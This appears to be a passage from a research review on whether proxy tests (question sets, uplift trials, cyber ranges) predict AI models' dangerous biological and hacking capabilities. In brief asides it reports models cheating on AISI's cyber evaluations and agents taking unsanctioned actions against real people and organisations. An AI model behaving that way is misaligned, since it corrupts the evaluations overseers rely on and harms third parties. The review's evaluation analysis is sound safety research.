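These are good results for less than 1% of the usual cost. The small error on SWE-bench Verified is less impressive than it looks, because that benchmark also has the weakest rank correlation. If models' scores are close together, even guessing the average score for every model gives a small error. A developer trying to tell which of two models programs better would be wrong about one time in five.

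With so few models, some questions will fit by luck. Thirteen models can produce only 8,192 patterns of right and wrong answers to each question. If every answer to the 60,000 questions were a coin toss, about 15 questions would still separate the six best agents perfectly from the other seven, with one group all right and the other all wrong. Song and colleagues leave out the model they are predicting when they choose the questions, so lucky matches should not inflate the reported accuracy. But the results are sensitive to the statistical method. On SWE-bench Verified, the rank correlation was only 0.39 until they allowed for noise in the agent scores by repeatedly resampling the tasks.

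The chosen questions show that this kind of closeness requires little resemblance. SWE-bench Verified consists entirely of text, yet 65 of the 100 questions that predict performance on it involve images, such as visual puzzles and questions about web pages. Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models could already do the basic coding questions, so their scores on those questions differed little. Scores on the visual questions varied more, and in this group the models that were better at pictures were also better at repairing software.

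Repairing software does not require vision, so if a developer improved a model's vision but not its programming, scores on the visual questions would predict progress in software repair that had not happened. All 14 models date from 2025 and 2026, so the comparison largely avoids the trend across many generations of models, but it still depends on how developers build models today. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the error may grow for a model with a different architecture or training method, and recommend updating the set of calibration models periodically.

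Evaluators of dangerous capabilities are mostly interested in the top scores, which are hard to predict from weaker models' scores even when nothing else changes. Kearns took each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the task to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 0.86 for the scores used in the fitting and 1.16 for the top scores. On a logic task called Web of Lies, it rose from 0.48 to 4.84.

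### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

Vaccaro and colleagues would use a similar regression to avoid repeating human trials for every new model. They propose to predict uplift from *n* benchmark scores:

*U* ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ.

Each β is the change in predicted uplift when that benchmark's score rises by one point. Researchers would estimate these values from models already tested in human trials. For a minor new version, they would usually run just the benchmarks, and would hold another human trial only as a spot check or if the forecast crossed a set threshold.

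The predictors would differ by field. For biology, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest combining graduate-level exams with a test of how reliably a model follows instructions. For computer security, they suggest tests of general coding ability and exploit writing. They hope this approach would encourage researchers to build benchmarks that predict uplift well.

The proposal is sensible, but there is hardly any data to fit it with. No study in their review of published trials reports uplift ratios for more than three models. With three data points, a regression with a constant and two benchmarks will normally fit perfectly, even if one of the benchmarks is irrelevant to uplift. The generation confound is also severe here, because if uplift is rising over time, almost any benchmark that is also improving will appear to predict it. The trials also use proxy tasks, so even an accurate forecast would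 only cover performance on those tasks, not on the harmful ones.

### Transfer of training

Researchers could avoid comparing different models by training a single model on one task and seeing whether it improves at another. On this approach, a proxy is close to its target if practice on the proxy improves performance on the target. One possible measure is

*T* = (gain on the target from training on the proxy) / (gain on the target from training on the target).

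Suppose a model finds 20% of the flaws in a set of real programs. A copy trained on hacking puzzles finds 26%, and a copy given the same amount of training on real programs finds 40%. The gains are 6 and 20 percentage points, so *T* = 6/20 = 0.3. The researchers would also have to train a third copy on something unrelated, because almost any training might teach a model to use its tools properly or check its answers.

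This is an experiment rather than a comparison of existing models, so it removes the generation confound. But the researchers need permission to train the model, enough examples of the proxy, and a way to measure performance on the target before and after training, which is still hard. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in training AI agents to do safety research that people cannot reliably check. A developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design an experiment that shows whether a model is honest. But the developer can't measure whether the training carried over if nobody can judge the experiment.

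Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, which are a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the transfer or better ways of judging the real task. Until then, they suggest experiments on tasks with known answers, such as research projects completed after the model's training data ends. For weapons, the equivalent would be to measure transfer between harmless tasks and assume that it works the same way for harmful ones. Experimenting directly on the harmful tasks would be undesirable because success would produce a more dangerous model.

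Transfer may also fail to measure what an evaluator usually wants to know, which is whether a model that passes the proxy can already do the target task. Suppose both tasks depend on reading computer code, and the model already reads code as well as either task requires. Training on one will not improve the other, so *T* will be close to zero, even though failing one would be strong evidence of failing the other. *T* can also be high when the proxy score is poor evidence about the target. For example, practice on hacking puzzles might make a model more persistent at every long task, including tasks that its puzzle score did not predict. Practice may also teach the model tricks that work only on puzzles, which would make its new score worse evidence about real attacks than its old one.

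### Broad tests or specific ones

If general ability explains most of the variation between models, evaluators could measure it well and worry less about matching each test to a threat. If it doesn't, they need tests of the particular abilities that attackers lack. METR's task guidance leans towards breadth, while Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals leans towards more specific tests.

METR's best argument is that nobody can list all the ways a capable agent could do harm. An agent that can carry out multi-day expert projects in software, security, research and business would be worrying even if it had failed a test for every attack anyone had thought of. METR therefore wants a fairly continuous measure of the "ability to do things in the world and achieve goals". It asks for tasks that are evenly spread in difficulty and that models fail for many reasons. Otherwise a small improvement,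 such as better web browsing, could let models complete many more tasks at once, a sudden jump that evaluators had not predicted.

METR's co-founder Beth Barnes also doubts that evaluators can identify the ability that holds a model back. She tells Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that extracting that ability and testing for it quickly would be great but is hard. She prefers to start from a threat model, work out what activities it involves, turn these into long realistic tasks, and only then look for shorter tests that capture the hard steps. Researchers have often picked a skill they thought required general intelligence, and then a model managed it in some other way. For example, she says that medical and legal exams predict fairly well how good a person will be at the job, but predict a model's performance much less well.

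Open Philanthropy prefers tests of offensive hacking to tests of general coding, and tests of the main bottlenecks in hacking to both. The best argument for this is that a threshold concerns a particular harm. A model can be excellent at programming and still be unable to find the kind of flaw an attacker needs. A developer who restricts that model because of its coding score limits its use for no benefit. It is a much worse mistake to clear a model that is mediocre at programming but unusually good at finding flaws. Developers also cannot tell from general scores whether a targeted precaution, such as removing biology from the training data, has worked.

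The two positions overlap more than this suggests. Barnes starts from threat models, and Open Philanthropy wants tasks that resemble professional work and require models to chain the steps together themselves. Open Philanthropy even suggests using one broad indicator, skill at AI research, as an early warning for fields such as biology and weapons development. It expects AI systems to become good at AI research before other research, because AI research gives quick feedback, needs little physical work and has plenty of training data. A high correlation between skill at AI research and skill in those other fields would not show which comes first.

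The large general factor is the best evidence for METR's approach, especially since much of it remains when researchers remove the trend over time or control for size. PACE also supports the approach, because scores on questions that are cheap to run and cover other subjects predicted how well agents would repair software. But this support is indirect. The general factor comes mostly from sets of short questions, and METR wants long practical tasks because it doubts that such questions show what an agent can do.

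The results on reasoning tests in *DEPART*, the clusters that remained after Krakauer removed the general component, and the size of the error that even a strong general factor leaves all support Open Philanthropy's position. General ability is also likely to predict performance least well on a bottleneck step, because otherwise competent people fail there. On this evidence, broad tests are good enough to show that a new generation of models needs a closer look, but a decision about a particular threshold needs a specific test.

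Open Philanthropy says it is an open question how reliably simple measures predict complex abilities, and whether the relationship changes with a model's size or architecture. A useful study would test many models from a single generation on both broad tasks like METR's and safe versions of the bottleneck steps. If the broad scores predicted the bottleneck scores, the case for specific tests would be much weaker.

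## Evidence from biology

Biology evaluations use substitute tasks that vary in how closely they resemble making a real weapon. Evaluators have asked models virology questions, had people write plans with a model's help, and watched beginners do harmless laboratory work. Models seem less useful as the tasks become more realistic. They outscore experts on the questions and noticeably help people with some of the plans, but in the laboratory trial, people with models finished no more often than people without them. The easier tests may exaggerate the danger, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that they do.

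### Questions about viruses

Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark in 2024. It has more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge, but they mostly cover what somebody would learn before or alongside the dangerous facts. Developers can also use them to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model. A high score shows that a model knows much of the relevant material, but it is weak evidence that the model could help somebody whose experiment has failed.

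The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) concern laboratory methods and troubleshooting, so each one stands for a moment when a researcher has to work out what to do next or what went wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test excludes explicitly hazardous material, and 172 of the 279 questions require images. The report also describes the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which asks similar questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. Its subject is therefore closer to the harmful task, but the model still only has to answer questions.

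Current models do far better on the VCT than virologists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of its Fable 5.1 model with looser safeguards for vetted users, reports a score of 58%, against an expert average of 22.1%. Experts averaged 21.1% on the text-only questions. Their scores are low partly because a solver has to pick out every true statement in a list and no false ones.

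The experts' scores also make the test hard to interpret. Anthropic considers a model's result notable if it reaches the expert average. Unless a few extreme scores distort that average, about half the experts would score below it. Many of them can presumably grow viruses, so a below-average score would be poor evidence that a person lacked the practical ability. A model that beats the average is good at diagnosing problems that somebody has already described, and perhaps photographed, for it.

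Small score differences between models are even less informative. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these changes meaningful.

### Written plans

Studies of written plans test people as well as the model. Researchers usually give some participants a model and others only the internet, ask both groups to write a plan or find information, and compare their scores. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the published studies and expressed the results as uplift ratios, where 1 means the model gave no help.

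| Written task | Who ran the study | Uplift ratio | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for acquiring a bioweapon | Anthropic, for the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 (significant) | not published |
| Plan for acquiring a bioweapon | Anthropic, for the release of Claude 4 | 2.5 with Opus 4 (significant), 1.7 with Sonnet 4 and 1.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (neither significant) | not published |
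| Reconstruction of a virus | Anthropic, for the release of Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 with Opus 4.5, 1.82 with Opus 4, 1.32 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not published |
| Research for creating a biological threat | OpenAI | 1.15 (not significant) | 100 people, 25 per condition |
| Plan for a bioweapons attack | RAND, an American research institute | 0.94 (not significant) | 15 teams, 4–6 per condition |

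Vaccaro and colleagues list four more results without ratios. Three are for biological or chemical tasks or questions about weapons of mass destruction, and one is for computer security. None was statistically significant. One of the studies had only eight people per group, and another had only ten. If a study with eight people per group had scored them only as passing or failing, and nobody had passed without the model, at least four of the eight with the model would have had to pass for the difference to be significant even in a one-sided test.

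The larger ratios are also hard to interpret. The study for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release found a ratio of 2.1, but the next study of acquisition plans found 1.5 for the same model. Chance, different participants or different marking could each explain the drop, and without the sample sizes nobody outside Anthropic can tell which is likely.

A ratio also depends on where the marking scale starts. Suppose plans average 20 marks out of 100 without a model and 50 with one, an uplift of 2.5. If the markers had given everybody ten extra marks for an easy opening section, the averages would have been 30 and 60 and the uplift would have been 2, even though the model helped just as much. Doubling the marks does not double the chance of success either, since a plan can earn most of its marks and still contain a mistake that ruins it.

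### The laboratory trial

Of these studies, the trial Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 comes closest to the harmful task. They describe it as the largest and longest of its kind. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. The experimenters gave each task as a goal, with no protocol and no instruction beyond safety training. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

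Hong and colleagues argue that their exercises match the harmful task because the two involve similar work. They call the three core tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production) the essential path for producing a virus, and point out that the exercises require dexterity, sterile technique, specialised equipment and procedures lasting several days. They withheld guidance to imitate a novice learning alone. The argument is sensible, but it rests on expert judgement about which steps the exercises share with the harmful task. The trial includes no calculation like Vaccaro and colleagues' similarity index, and no data on whether people who finish the exercises could also finish a real project.

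Some of the differences made the exercises easier than the real tasks. The experimenters kept the tasks disconnected for safety, and they supplied the DNA for the virus exercise, so somebody who had failed at DNA assembly could still attempt it. Other differences made the exercises harder. Unlike a determined attacker, participants had fixed hours and could not study the techniques at home, post a question on a forum, or email anybody for advice.

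Access to models made no detectable difference to how many people completed all three core tasks (5.2% with models, 6.6% without). The clearest sign of a benefit came in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% with models, 62.5% without). The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

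Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that access to the AI models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. They also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of participants got that far in the group with AI models than in the group without them.

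A modest gain on each task could become a large one over a whole project. If three tasks were independent and a model made success 1.42 times as likely on each, it would make success on all three 2.9 times as likely. The trial did not show this compounding. Hong and colleagues used their statistical model to estimate uplift on the core sequence directly and got 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial was unlikely to detect compounding even if it occurred.

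### Did the written tests exaggerate?

Hong and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between models' benchmark scores and their usefulness to novices in the lab. They had chosen the models participants used partly because they were among the best performers on the VCT and other biology benchmarks. They also cite Ho and Berg's 2025 review for Epoch AI, a research institute, to support the point that such benchmarks don't capture hands-on skill.

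The participants' records suggest a possible reason for that gap. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as those of participants without them. An expert might have caught the models' mistakes. Experts also write the benchmark questions, using technical language and including the relevant facts, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or which facts matter.

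Most VCT questions also require images, but 40% of the people with models never uploaded one, so they never used the ability those questions measure. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

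The alternative explanation is that models do help novices but the trial failed to detect the effect. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and outside experts and forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that, if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

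The trial was still large enough to exclude a very large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies around the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. The upper end of the trial's 95% interval for the core sequence is 2.62, so a fivefold effect is very unlikely for these people, models and tasks. The trial does not rule out a doubling, so the result is reassuring only if a doubling would not be dangerous.

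The age of the models is a more serious problem. Participants mostly used systems from the first half of 2025, and later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back in DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues mention a newer system, trained for biology, that makes far fewer errors in analysing sequences. Better models might not solve the novices' other difficulties. Participants who used the models more or uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. But participants chose how much to use the models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether more practice or better training would help.

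Real attackers may have scientific training. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026). A scientist can recognise a bad answer and already knows how to handle cells, so a trial with beginners could greatly understate how much a model would help one. But the incident doesn't show that most attackers would be scientists, since people who ask expert questions may be easier for a company to notice.

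Both explanations could be partly true, as Hong and colleagues say. The written studies and the laboratory trial used different models, people and scoring, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. The written studies also disagree with one another, with ratios from 0.94 to 2.5, although none involved bench work. All of those ratios fall inside the laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical task, so the trial's results are compatible with either no uplift or one as large as the largest in the written studies.

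The case that tests overstate how much a model helps with real lab work is stronger for question sets than for written plans. A model can outscore virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by a wide margin without bringing a novice close to a virologist's level of skill. To find out whether written plans also overstate a model's help, researchers could randomly assign people to work with or without a model, then have everyone write a protocol and carry out the work. They could then compare how much the model improved the protocols with how much it improved the lab work, for the same people and the same model.

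The trial also casts doubt on experts' ability to identify the bottleneck steps. Many had expected novices to struggle with cell culture because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without models managed it. DNA assembly and virus production were much harder than expected. Experts who misjudge which harmless exercises will stop a beginner may also misjudge which steps would stop an attacker, and developers rely on such judgements to choose their proxy tasks.

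### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers must make decisions despite this uncertainty. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce and use known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

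Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The summary bases this judgement mainly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had assessed three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across the tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2. The judgement on Opus 5.5 therefore depends heavily on the evidence about Mythos 5.1.

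For CB-1, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 three automated tests. The first consisted of two long exercises in planning the acquisition of a pathogen, on which the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the company's mark of 0.80. The second was the VCT, where it easily beat the expert average. The third tested whether the model could design DNA that would get past suppliers' screening and still assemble into a virus. The model met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, well short of even the "low concern" level. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that the results are a meaningful proxy for whether the designs would work. The automatic grading can reject valid designs and accept ones that would not produce a functional virus.

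None of these results shows that someone with a science degree could make a weapon with the model's help, and Anthropic doesn't claim they do. It says only that the model may cross the threshold, which is hard to determine with full confidence. It had treated earlier, less capable models as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, so it did the same with this one. Anthropic can no longer use the tests to rule the ability out, and for CB-1 it considers that enough reason to apply safeguards. The attackers in this threat model resemble the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial, but that trial tested much older models, so it can't establish whether newer ones would give such people enough help.

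The CB-2 judgement relies more on experts, who developed catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, another gave it 0, and none of the experts gave it a 4.

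Another exercise used a harmless analogue of the CB-2 question. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, were each paired with someone skilled at using language models. Each team had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

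This result seems to point towards CB-2, since the generalists did nearly as well as specialists. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise doesn't show how much the model contributed to the generalists' success. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, which is suggestive but doesn't replace a control group. The graders also judged plans rather than working crops, and these generalists were trained biologists.

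Anthropic gave more weight to the model's failures. It found that the model had weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, was overconfident, and made mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Reviewers found figures that were off by a factor of ten or more, and others that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model usually caught such errors, while others carried them forward, much as the novices in the laboratory did with wrong DNA sequences. These failures are more reassuring about amateurs than about the well-resourced team in the CB-2 threat model, which could probably hire people able to check the model's work.

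Some of the failures may also come from the version Anthropic tested. The experts generally used an earlier version trained without the usual safeguards, because the released model tends to refuse such requests. Anthropic says the weaknesses also appeared in the final Mythos 5.1 but may be more pronounced in the unsafeguarded version. If so, the red-team exercises understated what the final model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

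The result also depends on how Anthropic defines the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among recent policy changes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the change in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a review of an earlier system card. Under the old wording, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people trying to develop such weapons. Under the new wording, it must be able to replace scarce experts. Mowshowitz calls this strictly harder to reach, and argues that a shortage of brilliant virologists is only one of many barriers that together protect the public. A model that lowered several of the other barriers could be dangerous without replacing any experts.

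His objection matters in practice. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet concluded that it did not reach CB-2. The same evidence might well have put it over the threshold under the old wording. The new wording also changes which proxy tasks closely match the target. A test of whether the model saves a competent team time would have been directly relevant before, but the crop exercise is now a better match because it compares people with the scarce expertise to people without it.

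In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Mowshowitz also asked why Fable 5 needed stronger biology safeguards than Opus 5, which looked marginally better at virology. Anthropic said this was because Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how large a task should be. The explanation is plausible because question sets don't measure such faults well, but it means a qualitative judgement about how the model works outweighed its test scores. Anthropic was more cautious with Opus 5.5, which it released with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 despite judging it to be below CB-2.

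## Evidence from computer security

Breaking into a network is legal with its owner's permission, so tests in computer security range from small puzzles to intrusions into networks in daily use. Each kind of test reproduces different parts of a real attack.

| Test | Must the model find the weak point? | Must it chain many steps? | Must it avoid detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | Yes, but in one small system that certainly has one | Rarely | Rarely |
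| Known flaw in real software | Usually not | Rarely | No |
| Simulated network | Yes, though the designers have usually planted a route | Yes | Usually not |
| Real network, with permission | Yes, and there may be none | Yes | Partly, because the owner's staff know about the test |

### Puzzles and known flaws

Capture-the-flag challenges require real skills, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. They are also cheap and easy to mark. In April 2025, Hack The Box, a training company, held a capture-the-flag competition in which AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and did about as well on them as 403 human teams. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the humans did far better on the final challenges, which had several steps.

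RAND had people attempt a set of security puzzles with the help of chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025. Even participants with some security background almost never solved the harder puzzles in eight hours, and the chatbots produced no statistically significant uplift. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, later solved each of the same puzzles in under an hour, at a cost of less than $20 for the whole set. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human supervisor did little except deal with programs that had stalled.

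The models had changed, and the agent now ran the commands itself instead of advising a person. An evaluator who concluded from the first study that novices were harmless may have been right about novices using chatbots but wrong about novices using the same models with better tools.

A model can also pass without the skill the puzzle is meant to test. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

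Some tests use a known flaw in real software instead of an invented program. The code is as complicated as what an attacker would face, but somebody has already found the flaw, and the model's training data may describe it. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) objects that these tests lack the scope and noise of live systems. It points out that most real intruders exploit unpatched software and also reuse stolen passwords, trick users and combine several configuration mistakes.

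### AISI's simulated networks

A cyber range restores the long chain of steps in a real attack. The results in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, come mainly from a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

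Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to finish any. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial machinery. The early Mythos Preview failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial ones, so its failure was no evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. Long chains are realistic, but evaluators learn nothing about the steps after the point where the model stops. The later version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

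AISI considers its cyber ranges easier to attack than many real networks. Nobody defends them, they lack the usual defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The test attack is also short, while a real operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*.

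AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and protective software on the machines. The goal was administrative control of the research network. The designers planted no route to it and gave the models no hints.

In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardened cyber range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the models devised new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on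 its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy is still easier to attack than a real company in some ways and harder in others. It had no security staff to notice an intruder and respond, and AISI had to turn off some of Windows' protections for technical reasons. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But the models had no internet access or human help, and the network had none of the forgotten old machines and careless users that make real companies vulnerable. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

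The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI wants readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. These judgements are compatible because the models could have done better with more money, better software or a skilled operator, but nobody knows how much worse they would have done against a security team.

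### Whether puzzles predicted the results

Puzzle scores did little to predict that Mythos Preview would be the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones. It scored about 95% and 85% on AISI's two easiest levels of puzzle, in the same top group as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. None of those three had finished the range.

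Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of puzzles but finished The Last Ones slightly less often. This reversal is weak evidence against using puzzles as evaluation tasks. In the first reports, GPT-5.5 finished twice and Mythos Preview three times, and AISI's May figures put GPT-5.5 level with the early Mythos Preview. Even the later Mythos Preview's lead of 6 to 3 could be luck. If the two models were equally capable, the probability of a gap at least that large would be 37% under a standard significance test.

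The better explanation is that the puzzles had become too easy to rank the best models. AISI's suite had only six puzzles that would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, although AISI had limited both to 2.5 million tokens per puzzle. Epoch AI reports that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the two models were also nearly saturated, and that only newer ones showed that the later Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

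Results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show how the gap between two models can depend on the kind of test. All rows but the last come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that tested the models in cooperation with OpenAI.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
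| Separate tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real products with no planted flaw | 15% (34 of 226) | 38% (86 of 226) |
| AISI's Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

The separate tasks ranked the models correctly, but the small gaps between the models' scores did not indicate that one model would always fail on Zero Energy and the other always succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to full marks on two of the three kinds of task, so a better model could score only slightly higher on those.

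The evasion score hardly changed, and AISI's ranges require little or no evasion. The models' rapid progress on the ranges may therefore overstate their progress against companies with good security teams.

Predicted difficulty did not match the models' results well either. Irregular had sorted the real products into four difficulty levels. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra solved 30% of the medium challenges and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any at the top level. These results add to the doubts about testing only the "easiest" attacks, which the template for inability arguments allows.

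Puzzles were also a poor guide to when models would succeed. AISI tracks how long an expert would need to solve the puzzles that the best models solve 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

By a rough calculation, a forecast based on AISI's puzzles could have been off by nearly two years. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes on the puzzles. At one doubling every 4.7 months, models would have reached 20 hours, the estimated length of the range The Last Ones, in early 2028. Mythos Preview finished the range in April 2026. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the early version finished only three times in ten and had 40 times as many tokens to work with. But three successes in ten may be enough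 for an attacker, who also doesn't have to keep to AISI's token limit.

AISI's experience with earlier ranges did little to help it predict when a model would solve the next one, Zero Energy. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt.

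### Agents and professionals on a live network

Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with ten security professionals on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and up to ten hours to find weaknesses. The agents started from the same kind of machine as the professionals. A researcher watched every agent session and could stop it. This precaution seems wise given that agents in AISI's own tests have taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

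Scores rose with both the severity of a weakness and the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it. The professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4. The best AI system scored 95.2 and came second overall. It used several models controlled by ARTEMIS, a program the researchers wrote to divide long jobs among many agents, keep notes and check findings.

Lin and colleagues also had puzzle scores for some of the systems, from a set of challenges called Cybench.

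| Agent program and model | Cybench puzzles solved | Score on the live network | Professionals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | none |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | none |

ARTEMIS and CyAgent were almost equal on puzzles when both used GPT-5, but on the live network ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high. Lin and colleagues think ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge and mainly helps a model plan and keep going, which a short puzzle hardly requires. CyAgent marked its task complete in under two hours. With CyAgent, GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on the puzzles and lower on the network, though one run of each is too few to show that the order reversed.

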